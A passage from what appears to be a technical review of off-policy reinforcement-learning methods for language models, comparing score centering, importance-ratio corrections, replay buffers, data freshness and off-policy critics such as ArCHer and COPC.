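The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and storing every probability would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin therefore store only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and estimate the rest from the training engine. This matched exact centering in their tests and changed the running time by less than 1%.

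Lambert's December 2026 lecture covers score centering in a section on modern off-policy methods. He lists Ripple-65B and StableReinforce, from the training service Tinker, as examples of industry adoption.

### What matched comparisons show

This is one of the most crowded areas of the field. Yang and colleagues discuss ten GRPO variants that change the importance ratio or the clipping rule, and many more appeared in 2026. Papers often change several things at once, which makes their results hard to compare.

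Marek and Ryabinin compared the corrections using the same objective, optimizer and data. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-bit floating-point inference engine, training was stable even without correction and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When they stored the engine's attention data in only 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. With even cruder quantization, score centering reached 30%, TIS 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

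The best correction also depended on the kind of mismatch. In tests with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, PPO and DAPO still worked when the inference engine received new parameters only every 64 steps, but they collapsed under quantization. Score centering alone did well under quantization, but with stale data it worked best when combined with a limited importance ratio.

Marek and Ryabinin deliberately made the mismatch severe because the leading corrections were otherwise indistinguishable. They argue that mild drift would cause similar problems in longer runs, which is plausible, but their experiments were too short to confirm it. For a well-matched system, the choice among these corrections may matter little.

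Data freshness seems to matter more for agents. In the SAO experiments with a Python tool, a stricter clipping rule improved GRPO far more than the critic did. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye et al., 2026) found that score centering can still fail when the policy moves far from the one that generated the data, and added a KL penalty toward that older policy. Together with TIS, this gave the best scores on all six of the paper's agentic tasks, with a 14.3% relative gain over plain score centering on AppWorld. One changed action can lead an agent to a different page or file, so an old rollout may reveal little about what the current policy would encounter.

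### Learning from a stronger model's rollouts

Some developers use off-policy data deliberately. LUFFY adds demonstrations from a stronger model to the student's own GRPO groups. If a group contains seven failed attempts by the student and one correct demonstration, the demonstration gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Without the demonstration, all the advantages would be zero.

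Importance ratios cause a different problem here, because they can give little weight to the tokens that the student most needs to learn. If the teacher gave a crucial token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.01, the ratio is only 0.02, while familiar phrases count almost fully. Yang and colleagues report that LUFFY modifies the ratios to prevent such superficial imitation and a collapse in entropy.

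CHORD instead combines the GRPO loss with a supervised fine-tuning loss on the demonstrations, and changes the weight of the supervised loss during training so that the model moves gradually from imitating the demonstrations to exploring on its own. Both methods need a source of better answers, which a frontier developer may not have. Unlike on-policy distillation, both also train on text the teacher wrote.

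### Replaying the model's own rollouts

A replay buffer stores old rollouts so that training can use them again. Yang and colleagues describe several ways to choose among them:

| Method | What it replays | When |
|---|---|---|
| RLEP | Correct answers from earlier runs | At every update, mixed with fresh rollouts |
| RePO | Recent, high-reward or varied answers, depending on the version | After an initial period |
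| ARPO | One earlier success on the same task | When every new attempt fails |
| EFRame | High-advantage answers to hard questions | At regular intervals |
| RRL | Promising partial answers from early in training | As the model explores less |

ARPO trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, where success is rare. It replays successful attempts so that training can keep using them, but replay can't help until the agent has succeeded at least once.

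Replay could save a lot of computation. If half of each batch came from storage and generation took 70% to 90% of a synchronous step, each step would be 35% to 45% shorter. That is an upper estimate, because old rollouts usually improve the model less than new ones, so training might need more steps. If the stored rollouts come from an earlier run, as in RLEP, the computation used for that run also counts.

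The right measure is the total compute needed to reach a given accuracy, but few papers report enough to calculate it. Gholipour and colleagues compared 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient, including methods other than replay. Only 12 reported both using less compute for generation and needing fewer rollouts for learning. Replay methods therefore have a clear rationale, but much weaker evidence of savings than asynchronous training.

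### How fresh the data must be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) compared different degrees of freshness by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and instruction following. Offline DPO used only answers from the starting model. Semi-online DPO generated new answers with a copy of the model and updated that copy only periodically, while online DPO kept the copy up to date. Semi-online DPO, online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and all three did much better than offline DPO.

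So the data need refreshing, but not at every update. This agrees with the asynchronous results, in which corrected training tolerated data dozens of steps old.

Offline training has particular difficulty learning from wrong answers. In Marek and Ryabinin's tests with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it was stable only when no reward was negative. A negative reward lowers the log-probability of a wrong answer, which has no lower limit, so offline training can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped producing that answer. This can also damage related right answers. In on-policy training, the model soon stops sampling the wrong answer, so training stops penalizing it. TOPR, one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' survey, therefore gives less weight to failed answers that have become unlikely.

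*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Choi et al., 2025) argues that researchers have put less work into optimizing offline algorithms for reasoning than online ones. More work may therefore close part of the performance gap, but an offline dataset can't include the new mistakes that a model makes as it changes.

### Was the off-policy critic really unexplored?

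Yang and colleagues write that off-policy critics "remain unexplored for LLMs", but Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, had already trained one on stored rollouts. Their method works as follows:

1. An agent plays a game or uses a website, and a replay buffer stores every turn from all past attempts.
2. A critic learns the value of each message by bootstrapping from one turn to the next.
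3. The current policy writes new messages for situations in the buffer. The critic scores them, and REINFORCE makes the better ones more likely.

In step 3 of ArCHer, the current policy generates the messages, so the update needs no importance ratio. ArCHer never sends these messages to the environment, so the model can train many times on one stored situation. This is close to SAC, except that ArCHer uses a policy gradient and doesn't backpropagate through the critic.

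In Twenty Questions, PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Reusing old data also made training steadier. In another guessing game, learning was unstable when the buffer held only the latest 48 rollouts. Larger buffers made it stable, but increasing their size beyond a certain point brought no further gain.

The hundredfold figure probably doesn't carry over to current models. The policy was GPT-2, the messages were short, and PPO improved stably only with at least 1,024 rollouts per update. A 7-billion-parameter policy learned faster than GPT-2, but that test used a version of the game with only ten possible answers. Zhou and colleagues didn't compare ArCHer with GRPO, which was published in the same month.

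Newer asynchronous methods such as SAO also train critics on off-policy data, though the data is off-policy because rollouts arrive late rather than because they are reused. Hu and colleagues' method, COPC, also corrects what the critic learns from late rollouts.

Suppose a good step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, and the old policy then makes a mistake that reduces the chance to 0. With full returns, the good step gets an advantage of 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5. If the current policy is only half as likely to make that mistake, COPC can halve the mistake's weight, and the advantage becomes 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15. In practice, COPC keeps these weights within limits around 1.

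These are the average scores in their experiments, in percent:

| Method | Mathematics with tools, 4 billion parameters | Search, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| DAPO | 46.4 | 41.3 |
| SAO | 47.9 | 39.8 |
| AReaL | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC without the critic correction | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

The asynchronous system AReaL corrects for stale data only in the policy update. COPC also corrects the critic's targets and the advantages, which added 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search. Its final AIME 2025 scores were similar with staleness settings from 8 to 64 steps, and each step took only about 1% longer than with asynchronous PPO.

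"Unexplored" is therefore too strong a word. Critics that learn from stale rollouts have reached large-scale production with GLM-5.2. But ArCHer's more ambitious design, which keeps reusing a large store of old rollouts, has produced strong results only on small models and simple tasks.

### When value estimates diverge

Reinforcement-learning researchers call the combination of off-policy data, bootstrapping and function approximation the deadly triad, because it can make value estimates grow without limit. Function approximation means that one set of parameters produces the value estimates for many states, as in any neural network, so changing one estimate also changes others.

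A tiny critic shows how this happens. It has a single parameter $w$ and gives an early turn the value $w$ and a later turn the value $2w$. Both true values are zero, there is no discount, and the learning rate is 0.1. Updating the early turn toward the later one gives

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1\,(2w - w) = 1.1\,w$$

The update is meant to close the gap between the two estimates, but it raises the later one twice as much as the earlier one. After 100 updates, $w$ is almost 14,000 times its starting value.

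In complete on-policy rollouts, the later turn also appears, followed by its actual reward of zero. Training on that turn gives

$$w \leftarrow w + 0.1 \times 2\,(0 - 2w) = 0.6\,w$$

Alternating the two updates multiplies $w$ by 0.66 each time, so $w$ shrinks toward its correct value. The estimates diverge only if the data contain the early turn much more often than the later one, which can happen when a buffer selects particular turns for replay.

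Removing any of the three ingredients prevents this kind of divergence. Using full returns removes bootstrapping, because the critic then learns the early turn's value from the actual reward. This may be one reason several of the most stable recipes train their critics only on final rewards.

ArCHer keeps all three ingredients and adds safeguards from classical reinforcement learning. It computes targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, trains two critics, and uses the lower estimate. Data from new games also corrects the critic when the policy starts to exploit the critic's errors.

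Those safeguards weren't enough when Zhou and colleagues trained an agent offline, using recorded games of Twenty Questions and no new ones. When they used REINFORCE to train the policy on the critic's estimates, without keeping it close to the recorded messages, the agent scored −20, the lowest possible score. Imitating the best recorded games scored −15.4, and a version that stayed close to the recorded messages scored −14.1. The critic was therefore useful only while the policy stayed close to the critic's training data.
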